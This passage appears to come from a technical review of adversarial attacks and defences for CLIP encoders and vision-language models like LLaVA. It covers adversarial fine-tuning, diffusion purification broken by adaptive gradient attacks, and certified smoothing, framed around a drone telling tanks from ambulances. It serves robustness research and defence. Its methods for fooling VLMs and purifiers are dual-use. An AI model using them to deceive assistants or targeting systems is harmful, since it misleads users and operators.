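$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.05, no cosine can change by more than 0.01. An image with cosines of 0.25 for "tank" and 0.22 for "ambulance" would still be classified as a tank. The same inequality holds for an attacked image's embedding, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD only estimates how far an attacker could move that embedding.

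The argument for replacing the encoder has a gap, because the loss covers one embedding for the whole image while LLaVA uses a separate vector for each patch. Experiments must check whether those vectors also stay close to the originals. The FARE team fine-tuned the encoder that LLaVA uses for two passes over ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5, changed nothing else, and ran a series of attacks much like the one Malik and colleagues used. The table reports CIDEr scores on COCO for captioning and the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2 for question answering.

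| Encoder, with training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
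| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE kept more of LLaVA's ability on clean images at both training budgets. Under attack, FARE was better at captioning, but the two methods were about equal at question answering.

The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that stealth attacks on users "are no longer possible" with the new encoder. The claim fits attacks that make LLaVA write a sentence of the attacker's choosing, but only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted those. Untargeted attacks at 4/255 still cut the best encoder's caption score by 60%, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to hide an object, such as a tank.

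### Captions, descriptions and web data

Four later methods try to improve on TeCoA and FARE by giving the encoder richer text to match.

Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's loss with a second term that matches each attacked photograph to a caption of about 50 words, written by a vision-language model. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered average accuracy under attack from 25.8% to 24.3%, so descriptions of colour, shape and size seem to help a little.

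*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the attacks used for training. The researchers attacked photographs of six kinds of animal by lowering each one's similarity to a simple label such as "a photo of a dog". This worked every time, but only 64.8% of the photographs also became less similar to longer descriptions of the animal, or 28.6% on a measure that compares parts of the photograph with those descriptions. Rewording a query may therefore weaken a prepared perturbation more than the early blog post about CLIP suggested. But an attacker can target several descriptions at once, and the paper's method, SAFT, does this during training, using five descriptions of each class written by a language model.

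Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, repeats CLIP's original contrastive training with attacked images, using a million image-caption pairs from the web. It also adds two penalties. One limits how far the embeddings of attacked images drift, and when used alone it raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%. The other limits changes in the probabilities that an image matches each caption, and it raised accuracy under attack from 34.9% to 37.4%.

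Dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT), by Wang and colleagues, adds half of FARE's loss to a caption term:

$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^+))+0.2,\;0\big)$$

Here $t^+$ is the photograph's own caption, and $t^-$ is the most similar of the wrong captions in the same batch. If the cosines are 0.30 for the right caption and 0.25 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero when the right caption's cosine is 0.2 higher. The choice of wrong caption is crucial. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar one, which is usually far away already, accuracy under attack was only 0.2%. Most of DAFT's protection comes from FARE's loss, which gave 37.7% on its own and 38.9% with the caption term.

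All four studies used AutoAttack, though Wang and colleagues ran only two of its component attacks. Each pair of numbers in the table gives average accuracy on clean images, then under attack. A dash marks a figure missing from that comparison.

| New method | Held-out datasets | Attack budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT | 16 | 4/255 | – | 43.3 / 21.8 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 51.6 / 25.8 |
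| SAFT | 15 | 1/255 | – | 43.1 / 23.6 | 58.7 / – | 55.3 / 30.1 |
| AdvFLYP | 14 | 1/255 | 62.0 / 0.05 | 51.4 / 32.2 | 59.5 / 21.0 | 55.8 / 37.7 |
| AdvFLYP | 14 | 4/255 | 62.0 / 0.02 | 51.4 / 2.5 | 59.5 / 0.1 | 55.8 / 4.0 |
| DAFT | 11 | 2/255 | 76.4 / 0.0 | 40.4 / 26.9 | 58.3 / 37.7 | 57.4 / 38.9 |
| DAFT | 11 | 4/255 | 76.4 / 0.0 | 40.4 / 16.5 | 58.3 / 21.6 | 57.4 / 23.0 |

AdvFLYP lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points and DAFT lowers it by 19. SAFT's drop is harder to determine because Zhang and colleagues compared it with a CLIP model they had fine-tuned on small, clean photographs. That model averaged 52.7%, which makes SAFT look more accurate than ordinary CLIP. Xing and colleagues tested a CLIP model of the same size without fine-tuning, and it averaged 65.6% on 13 of the same datasets. SAFT averages 56.4% on those 13, so it probably lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points.

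### Why the studies disagree

FARE was much less robust than TeCoA in Xing and colleagues' tests but much more robust in Wang and colleagues'. The strength of the training attacks probably explains part of the difference. Xing and colleagues trained with two attack steps at 1/255, while Wang and colleagues used ten steps at 4/255. FARE starts from an encoder that already has zero loss on clean images, so weak attacks may change it little. In Xing and colleagues' tests, its clean accuracy was within three points of the original CLIP's, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained every method on COCO, which labels only 80 kinds of object. This probably weakened TeCoA most, because it depends on labels.

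The choice of training images may matter more than the newer loss functions. Waseda and colleagues tested the FARE team's published 2024 model, which has the same CLIP design as DAFT but was trained on ImageNet. On the nine datasets that the two studies share, it averaged 25.9% under attack at 4/255, while DAFT averaged 18.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The FARE model that Wang and colleagues trained on COCO, which has about a tenth as many photographs as ImageNet, averaged 17.1%. The two studies may have used different test photographs and label wordings, but the published FARE model's seven-point lead over DAFT is much larger than DAFT's lead over the COCO version.

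Captions seem to help when the images stay the same. Xing and colleagues used a vision-language model to caption ImageNet, then trained on those captions with their own method. Average accuracy under attack was 36.9%, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT, which used ImageNet's labels. Switching to web images and captions raised the 36.9% only to 37.7%.

A single dataset can also change which method has the higher average. When Waseda and colleagues applied QT-AFT to a larger CLIP model, its accuracy under attack averaged 24.7% over 12 datasets, behind FARE's 25.5%. One of the 12 was PCAM, a set of tissue images with two possible labels. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without the attack, which suggests that it gave every image the same label. An attack can't change constant answers like these, but they are useless for classification. Without PCAM, QT-AFT averages 24.3% and FARE 23.5%.

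### Gains that shrink under stronger attacks

The most worrying result is for TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method that trains the encoder to give weight to the parts of an attacked image that match its label. In Xing and colleagues' tests at 1/255, its accuracy was 37.9% under ten steps of PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. This gap suggests that training made the gradients less useful to PGD without removing the harmful perturbations.

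Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% for the same method under AutoAttack, also at 1/255. They trained it on a different dataset, so both results could be right. But some of their AutoAttack results look too high. On the dataset used for training, TGA-ZSR scored 49.0% under AutoAttack and 47.9% under PGD, although AutoAttack should rarely be the weaker attack.

This matters for SAFT because Zhang and colleagues built it on TGA-ZSR's loss function. SAFT's average lead over TGA-ZSR was 3.9 points under 100 steps of PGD but only 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

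The number of descriptions per class also mattered a lot. Zhang and colleagues tried every number from one to ten on four datasets, three of which count towards SAFT's held-out average. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 43.9% to 53.2% with no steady trend, and five of the ten settings did worse than TGA-ZSR, which averages 47.1% on those datasets. Zhang and colleagues chose the best setting, so some of SAFT's advantage may be luck.

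They also trained a version on ImageNet. It averaged 64.2% accuracy on clean images from the same 13 datasets, almost as high as the original CLIP. It would be the most attractive model here if its robustness held up, but the study reports no AutoAttack result for its zero-shot classification. PMG-AFT was slightly more robust than this version under PGD.

AdvFLYP's lead over TeCoA also shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 5.6 points at 1/255 to 3.8 at 2/255 and 1.5 at 4/255. Xing and colleagues trained both at 1/255. DAFT's lead over FARE stays at one or two points, but that is about as much as SAFT's average varied when Zhang and colleagues repeated its training three times.

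### Vehicles and satellite images

Averages over many datasets hide how badly these models do on the ones most relevant to identifying military targets. DAFT's results vary widely:

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | DAFT, clean | DAFT, 2/255 | DAFT, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday animals and vehicles (STL-10) | 99.5% | 93.7% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Models of car (Stanford Cars) | 78.6% | 57.3% | 22.6% | 7.1% |
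| Models of aircraft (FGVC Aircraft) | 32.7% | 24.1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 63.1% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 4.4% |

STL-10 has broad categories such as "car" or "ship", while the next two datasets require identifying the exact model. When the right and wrong classes look alike, a smaller perturbation is enough to cause an error. Telling one armoured vehicle from another is probably closer to the two harder tasks.

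EuroSAT has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. On unaltered images, DAFT did little better than that, and FARE scored 10.1%. Fine-tuning on ground-level photographs had destroyed most of CLIP's ability to classify satellite images. FARE needs no labels, so a developer could add unlabelled overhead images to the training data, which might prevent much of this loss.

Adversarial fine-tuning also makes models worse at reading text in images. With the DAFT encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about such text fell from 45.3% to 25.2% on clean images. This would be a serious drawback for a system that had to read vehicle markings.

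### Prompt tuning, text encoders and training from scratch

Some methods keep the encoder's weights fixed. Adversarial prompt tuning trains a small set of values added to CLIP's input until attacked images match their correct labels, which changes far fewer parameters than fine-tuning. In the first TeCoA experiments, prompts added to the image worked better than fine-tuning when training used no text, but fine-tuning worked better when text guided training.

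Xing and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the text encoder along with the image encoder, which lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. They suspect that this distorted the text encoder for no benefit, because the attacked images never pass through it. A more robust text encoder would help against an attacker who can alter the text, but this threat is less pressing in a targeting system, where the operator normally writes the descriptions.

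Double Visual Defense (2025) trains the encoder on attacked images from the start, which takes more compute than the other options. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with an encoder of this kind, and its average caption score at 8/255 was about twice what Wang and colleagues measured with the DAFT encoder. With ordinary CLIP, both studies measured scores close to 1, which suggests that their attacks were about equally strong. On clean COCO photographs, LLaVA lost only 1 point with the encoder Malik and colleagues used, compared with 16 for DAFT.

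Malik and colleagues built their version of LLaVA around the new encoder, while Wang and colleagues only swapped the encoder, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Still, brief fine-tuning probably can't replace all the fragile patterns that CLIP learned from 400 million images. A company that trains its own encoder could avoid much of the trade-off if it can pay for the extra computation.

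### Larger budgets and patches

Most of these tests use perturbation budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, while transfer attacks on commercial assistants usually use 8/255 or 16/255. At 8/255, the DAFT encoder's average score on two captioning datasets fell from 80.8 to 20.6, and its accuracy on four question-answering datasets fell from 47.5% to 16.6%. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored close to zero on both tasks, so the DAFT encoder still gave some protection.

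Wang and colleagues' attack isn't directly comparable to transfer attacks, because their attacker had the model's weights. Perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP encoders would probably do less damage to a fine-tuned encoder than a white-box attack would, as was the case with Mądry and colleagues' network. But an attacker can add fine-tuned encoders to the set of surrogates. The FARE team has published its encoder's weights, so an attacker has white-box access to the encoder in any system that uses it unchanged.

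All the fine-tuning results here limit the change to each pixel value, whereas a patch can completely change a small part of the picture. Training an encoder only on changes of up to 4/255 doesn't expose it to regions that change by up to 255/255. A vehicle's crew can add a painted panel much more easily than they can make a tiny, precise change to every pixel of a drone's video.

### When partial robustness is worth its cost

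The argument for using these encoders anyway is that they take little computation to train and make attacks harder. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning with SAFT took about three hours on one high-end graphics processor. A developer can put a FARE or DAFT encoder into an existing assistant without retraining the language model.

The attacker also needs a larger perturbation to do the same damage. With the DAFT encoder, LLaVA's COCO caption score was still 30.6 at 8/255, while ordinary LLaVA scored 7.9 at 2/255. This would be a real obstacle for an attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed, but it would matter much less to one who can paint a vehicle in plain view.

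The defender also pays on every clean image. Suppose a share p of images are attacked, fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by c points, and it raises accuracy under attack by r points. The fine-tuned encoder makes fewer mistakes overall if

$$p>\frac{c}{c+r}$$

For DAFT at 2/255, c is 19.0 and r is 38.9, so more than 33% of images would have to be attacked. For AdvFLYP at 1/255, the threshold is 14%. For FARE inside LLaVA, tested on VQAv2 at 4/255, it is 17%.

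Few systems face attacks that often, but this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, DAFT's threshold falls to about 5%. An operator could also keep both encoders and use the fine-tuned one only for images from untrusted sources, where attacks are more likely.

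## Diffusion purification and other test-time defences under adaptive attack

Instead of retraining an encoder, a developer can clean each image before the encoder processes it or correct the encoder's output afterwards. These test-time defences don't change the model's weights, so they can be added to a finished system. Their published results are often much better than those of adversarial fine-tuning, but most were measured against attacks that didn't account for the defence or couldn't compute useful gradients through it.

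### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model as a filter, which they named DiffPure. It works in three steps:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming image.
2. Run a pretrained diffusion model backwards from that noise level to produce a clean image.
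3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_a$ is the attacked image, ε is random noise and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level $t^*$ rises. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps, which makes α about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41/255, five times the largest change that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make to any pixel value.

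The perturbation is a precise pattern, and the added noise largely masks it. The diffusion model was trained only on ordinary images, so it should replace the lost detail with detail typical of those images. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily more alike as the defender adds more noise. The proof doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any particular attacked image correctly.

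Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes the features that distinguish a tank from a truck. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that as more noise was added, DiffPure's accuracy steadily rose under attack and fell on clean images.

### One claim, re-evaluated

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, better than the best adversarial training of the time. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, and then Li and colleagues attacked the same defence with better gradients. The ADBM paper brings the results together:

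| Attack | How it obtains the gradient | DiffPure's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Solves a second equation backwards (the adjoint method) | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Goes through a shortened version of the purifier | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Goes through the whole purifier | 45.83% |

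DiffPure's accuracy on clean images was about 90% throughout, so the differences come from the attacks. Lee and Kim also report 46.84% accuracy under attack, probably for a different classifier. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, independently reduced it to about 45–47% with another method.

Li and colleagues then doubled the number of attack steps and, in a separate test, the number of random draws per step. Neither change lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points, which suggests that their attack was already close to as strong as an attack of this type can be.

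### Why the early attacks failed

Kang and colleagues describe three obstacles to computing gradients through diffusion purification. DiffPure can run a network with tens of layers hundreds of times in a row, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers and may vanish or explode. Storing the intermediate results takes too much memory. Because the purifier draws new noise on each run, a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next.

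An attack on a purification defence can fail because its gradients are inaccurate, even when many harmful perturbations exist. The adjoint method saves memory and gives exact gradients in theory, but errors in its numerical solver can distort them. When Lee and Kim instead computed the gradients directly through a shortened purifier, keeping the rest of the attack the same, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 74.38% to 46.84%.

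The remedy has two parts. To get the full gradient within the available memory, the attacker stores only the intermediate images and recomputes each denoising step when the gradient calculation reaches it. To deal with the randomness, the attacker purifies the image N times at every attack step and averages the gradients:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(P_n(x)),\,y\big)$$

Here $P_n$ is the purifier with its n-th random draw, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The random error in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so averaging 20 draws reduces it by a factor of about 4.5.

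Adaptive attacks on diffusion purification take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used 200 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, or 400,000 runs of the diffusion network for each image, not counting the gradient calculations. A limited test in *Keep It Real* (2025) processed about 16 images a day on each A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The amount of computation required helps explain why weak evaluations lasted so long.

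Researchers disagree about whether averaging is enough. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that only some random draws are easy to attack, so the gradient averaged over all of them can point in a useless direction. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reply that the earlier attacks had faulty gradient code. With correct code, DiffHammer beat the plain averaged attack on DiffPure by only 3 images out of 256, and did clearly worse on another purifier, GDMP. This is good evidence that correct gradients matter more than a strategy for choosing draws.

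Faulty gradients can make a defence look far more robust than it is, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This purifier generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software doesn't compute gradients through that guidance by default, so the attacks in the original tests had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the defence appeared to keep 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With working gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to 25.78%, even when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

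### Repeated draws and smoother changes

Most early tests purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the classifier was right. A single trial understates the risk if an attacker can submit the same image again. Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times at every attack step and counted the attack as successful if any copy fooled the classifier. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.19% under this rule and 39.45% under a majority vote of the ten copies.

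The first figure partly reflects repeated attempts, since the attack could run for 100 steps and stopped at its first success. It is still the more relevant figure for a drone that acts on any single detection, because the camera captures many frames of the same vehicle and the purifier adds new random noise to each.

Even the majority vote protects mainly against changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, which the purifier's noise hides well. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that spreads smoother changes over neighbouring pixels. It sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, but uses a standard measure of visual similarity to keep the image close to the original. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with majority voting to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two diffusion purifiers, and both scored 0.0%. TARO's own purifier did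 better in its developers' test.

Adversarial training now gives better protection against the standard attack, and the leading network on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. But it doesn't solve the problem of smooth changes. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the smooth attack reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the purifier itself with ADBM, which trains the diffusion model to turn noised attacked images back into clean ones. DiffPure instead assumes that attacked images look like clean ones once noise is added to both. ADBM raised accuracy under attack by 4.4 points on average, a modest gain compared with the 25 points DiffPure had lost in re-evaluation.

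### Counterattacks and corrections for CLIP

Several defences for CLIP avoid diffusion models and rely on how its embeddings behave. Xing, Zhao and Sebe introduced one of the best known, test-time counterattack (TTC), in 2025. They noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, as though the attack had pushed the image into an unusually stable spot. TTC measures

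$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+\delta_0)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

where f is CLIP's image encoder and $\delta_0$ is the noise. If τ is below a threshold, TTC runs a short attack of its own, changing the image so that its embedding moves as far as possible from where it started.

Malik and colleagues had found the opposite, that noise moves attacked images further than clean ones. The strength of the noise may explain the disagreement. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that increasing the noise from weak (4/255) to strong (32/255) shifted the embeddings of attacked images much more than those of clean ones. Its defence uses this difference to detect attacks. It then adds counter-noise whose strength depends on the image, and combines the predictions for several flipped and cropped copies.

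A basic weakness of TTC, as Su and Balogh (2025) point out in *ATAC*, is that moving the embedding away from the attacker's position doesn't necessarily bring it back towards the right answer. In Deng and colleagues' tests at 1/255, TTC kept 39.17% accuracy under ten steps of PGD but only 6.89% under AutoAttack, although neither attack took the defence into account. In Su and Balogh's tests at 4/255, an attack designed for TTC cut its average accuracy on six datasets from 16.46% to 1.28%.

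Su and Balogh's own defence, ATAC, shows how misleading an attack that ignores the defence can be. ATAC flips and rotates the image, measures how the embedding shifts, and corrects the embedding if the shifts all point in a similar direction. Under such an attack at 4/255, it averaged 80.94% accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 60.20% on clean images. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it correctly classified 65.55% of attacked photographs and 16.45% of clean ones.

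According to Su and Balogh, an untargeted attack pushes an image's embedding directly away from the correct label, so the direction of the push reveals that label. ATAC estimates this direction and reverses it, in effect getting the label from the attack rather than from a better understanding of the photograph. A targeted attack reveals less about the correct label because it pulls the embedding towards a chosen wrong one. On six datasets, switching to a targeted attack lowered ATAC's accuracy from 81.36% to 35.44%, even though the attack still didn't take the defence into account.

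Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC. The first is meant to keep the correction from switching on, and it left 24.25% accuracy. The second switches the correction on and attacks the corrected result. It left 7.21% accuracy, compared with 76.67% under the ordinary attack on the same datasets, and took about 0.65 seconds per image. ATAC's simplicity makes it quick to run but also quick to attack, whereas a serious attack on a diffusion purifier can take more than an hour per image.

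FPT-Noise has some of the same warning signs. Deng and colleagues report that it raises CLIP's average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 0.07% to 56.86%, while lowering accuracy on clean images by less than a point. But they assume that attackers know CLIP's weights and nothing about the defence. Its accuracy was also slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD (55.11%), although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, and on STL-10 it was slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Since FPT-Noise uses the same kind of counterattack as TTC, an adaptive attack would probably remove much of its advantage.

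*CLIPure* (2025) purifies CLIP's embedding instead of the pixels, which takes far less computation. One version measures how plausible an embedding is with a diffusion model of embeddings, and the other uses cosine similarity. The paper reports 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, both under AutoAttack. These figures are about 16 and 10 points higher than those of the RobustBench leaders.

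Results this good need to be confirmed with a specialised attack. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients, so AutoAttack alone isn't enough to show that a purifier is robust. CLIPure may be easier to attack properly because it has far fewer steps for a gradient to pass through. A search in December 2026 found no independent adaptive test of CLIPure or FPT-Noise.

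Newer work has mostly kept the lenient assumption. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its attacks on plain CLIP and argues that this is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what an operator has added. But this assumption is a poor basis for comparing defences. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), the fine-tuned FARE encoder lost only about 2 points of accuracy at 4/255, compared with about 28 in Waseda and colleagues' tests. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* probably computed its attack on plain CLIP, which would make every defended model look stronger than it is. Even so, TTC kept only 0.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

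### Purifying what an assistant sees

Multimodal assistants often need small details in an image, which creates another problem for diffusion purifiers. Many purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM. Shrinking and purifying unattacked photographs lowered its accuracy on questions about text by 35.7 points. Purifying the full-size images in overlapping tiles lowered it by only 4.0 points, but required a vote over 20 purified copies.

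The same could happen to vehicles in aerial images. If a purifier shrinks a frame from 960 to 256 pixels wide, a vehicle 20 pixels long becomes about 5 pixels long.

Lin and colleagues also asked the model to pick a product from a simulated shopping page with five photographs, one of which the attacker had altered by up to 64/255. The percentages are the share of pages on which the model still picked the right product:

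| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| DiffCAP, a purifier designed for VLMs | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| DC-4, a four-step diffusion purifier | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The last row looks like the best purification result in this section, and the extra noise lowered the score on clean pages by only about two more points. But the adaptive attack used 60 steps with two random draws each, while Li and colleagues needed 200 steps and 20 draws against DiffPure. Lin and colleagues themselves treat the adaptive results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds.

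The results for unaware attackers are still useful because they roughly apply to someone who computes a perturbation on public encoders and sends it to a system they have never studied. DC-4 would stop many such attempts.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that nobody has yet published a successful adaptive attack on CoDefend, another purifier for multimodal models. Given how DiffPure fared under adaptive attack, this is weak evidence that CoDefend is robust unless someone has seriously tried to break it.

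### Delay on a drone

Nie and colleagues' project page says that DiffPure takes too long for real-time tasks. Later methods are much faster, but the fastest are also the ones that do worst against adaptive attackers:

| Method | Graphics processor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no defence | RTX 4090 | 3.4 milliseconds per image |
| TTC | RTX 4090 | 33 to 35 milliseconds per image |
| FPT-Noise | V100 | 44 milliseconds per image |
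| DC-4 | H100 | 1.05 seconds per purified copy of a page |
| The same purifier with 200 steps | H100 | 45.57 seconds per purified copy of a page |

Video at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, and TTC alone would take all of it on a powerful desktop card. DC-4 used four purified copies of each shopping page, which required about 4.2 seconds of computation on one of the fastest data-centre processors. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 63 metres in that time. These processors draw hundreds of watts, whereas a small drone's computer may have to run on a few tens, so the delays on a drone would be longer.

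Using fewer denoising steps makes purification much faster. Li and colleagues found that, with a sampler that adds no new noise during denoising, cutting DiffPure from 100 steps to one left its accuracy under attack almost unchanged, at about 41%, and lowered its clean accuracy only from 93.5% to 91.8%. The operator could also save time by purifying only the relevant part of the frame. DC-4 took 0.29 seconds for one 256-by-256 image, a bit more than a quarter of the time it needed for a full page.

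Purifying only a small region suits a second check on a target the system has already found, such as an ambulance that an attacker has made look like a tank, when a delay of a second or two may be acceptable. Regional purification doesn't help with a tank that an attacker has hidden, because the detector never marks a region to check. The drone would have to purify every frame in full.

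## Mathematical guarantees from denoised smoothing

A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against the next one, as DiffPure did. A mathematical guarantee, or certificate, rules out every attack up to a stated size, including those not yet invented. The usual way to get one for a large model is to have it classify thousands of copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and count how often it predicts each class.

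### Randomised smoothing

The method in its standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier, add fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common label. Call this voting system the smoothed classifier. No perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

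can change its answer. R is the certified radius, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The most common label wins a share $p_A$ of the votes, and the runner-up wins $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The length of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

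Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "tank" and 5% "ambulance". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.05)$ is −1.64, R is 0.25 × 2.92, or 0.73. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume that all the copies not labeled "tank" get the same label, which raises $p_B$ to 0.10 and lowers R to 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image shifts all its noisy copies equally, and the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest, and even that classifier keeps a vote share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ after a perturbation δ. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could cut the vote for "tank" from 90% to 61% at worst, which is still a majority.

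The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a foundation model of any size. It also holds against an attacker who has the weights, knows the defence and can search for as long as they like.

The true vote shares are unknown, so the defender has to estimate them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Everyday predictions need far fewer copies. With 100, the system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, but it abstained on 12% of them because the vote was too close. An attacker can force abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, and an abstention may be enough for someone hiding a tank.

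The number of noisy copies also limits the radius the defender can certify. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest certifiable radius at this confidence level is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 1.5σ with 100. Certifying a larger radius therefore mostly requires adding more noise, which destroys detail the classifier needs.

### Adding a pretrained denoiser

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. At a radius of 0.5, this raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images labelled correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Training the denoiser without access to the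 classifier gave 31%. They also put a denoiser in front of image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without needing the companies' weights.

The proof applies to the denoiser and classifier combined as a single classifier. A poor denoiser lowers the vote share and shrinks the certified radius, but it can't make the certificate false.

Salman and colleagues had to train their denoisers specially. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters, built to generate pictures. They classified the denoised images with BEiT, a transformer with 305 million parameters that correctly labels 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. They trained neither model for robustness. The last column of the table shows how far each pixel value could change if an attacker spread the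 perturbation evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image.

| Radius | Best earlier certified accuracy | Certified accuracy with the diffusion denoiser | Its accuracy with no attack | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% | 0.7/255 |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% | 77.1% | 1.0/255 |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% | 2.0/255 |

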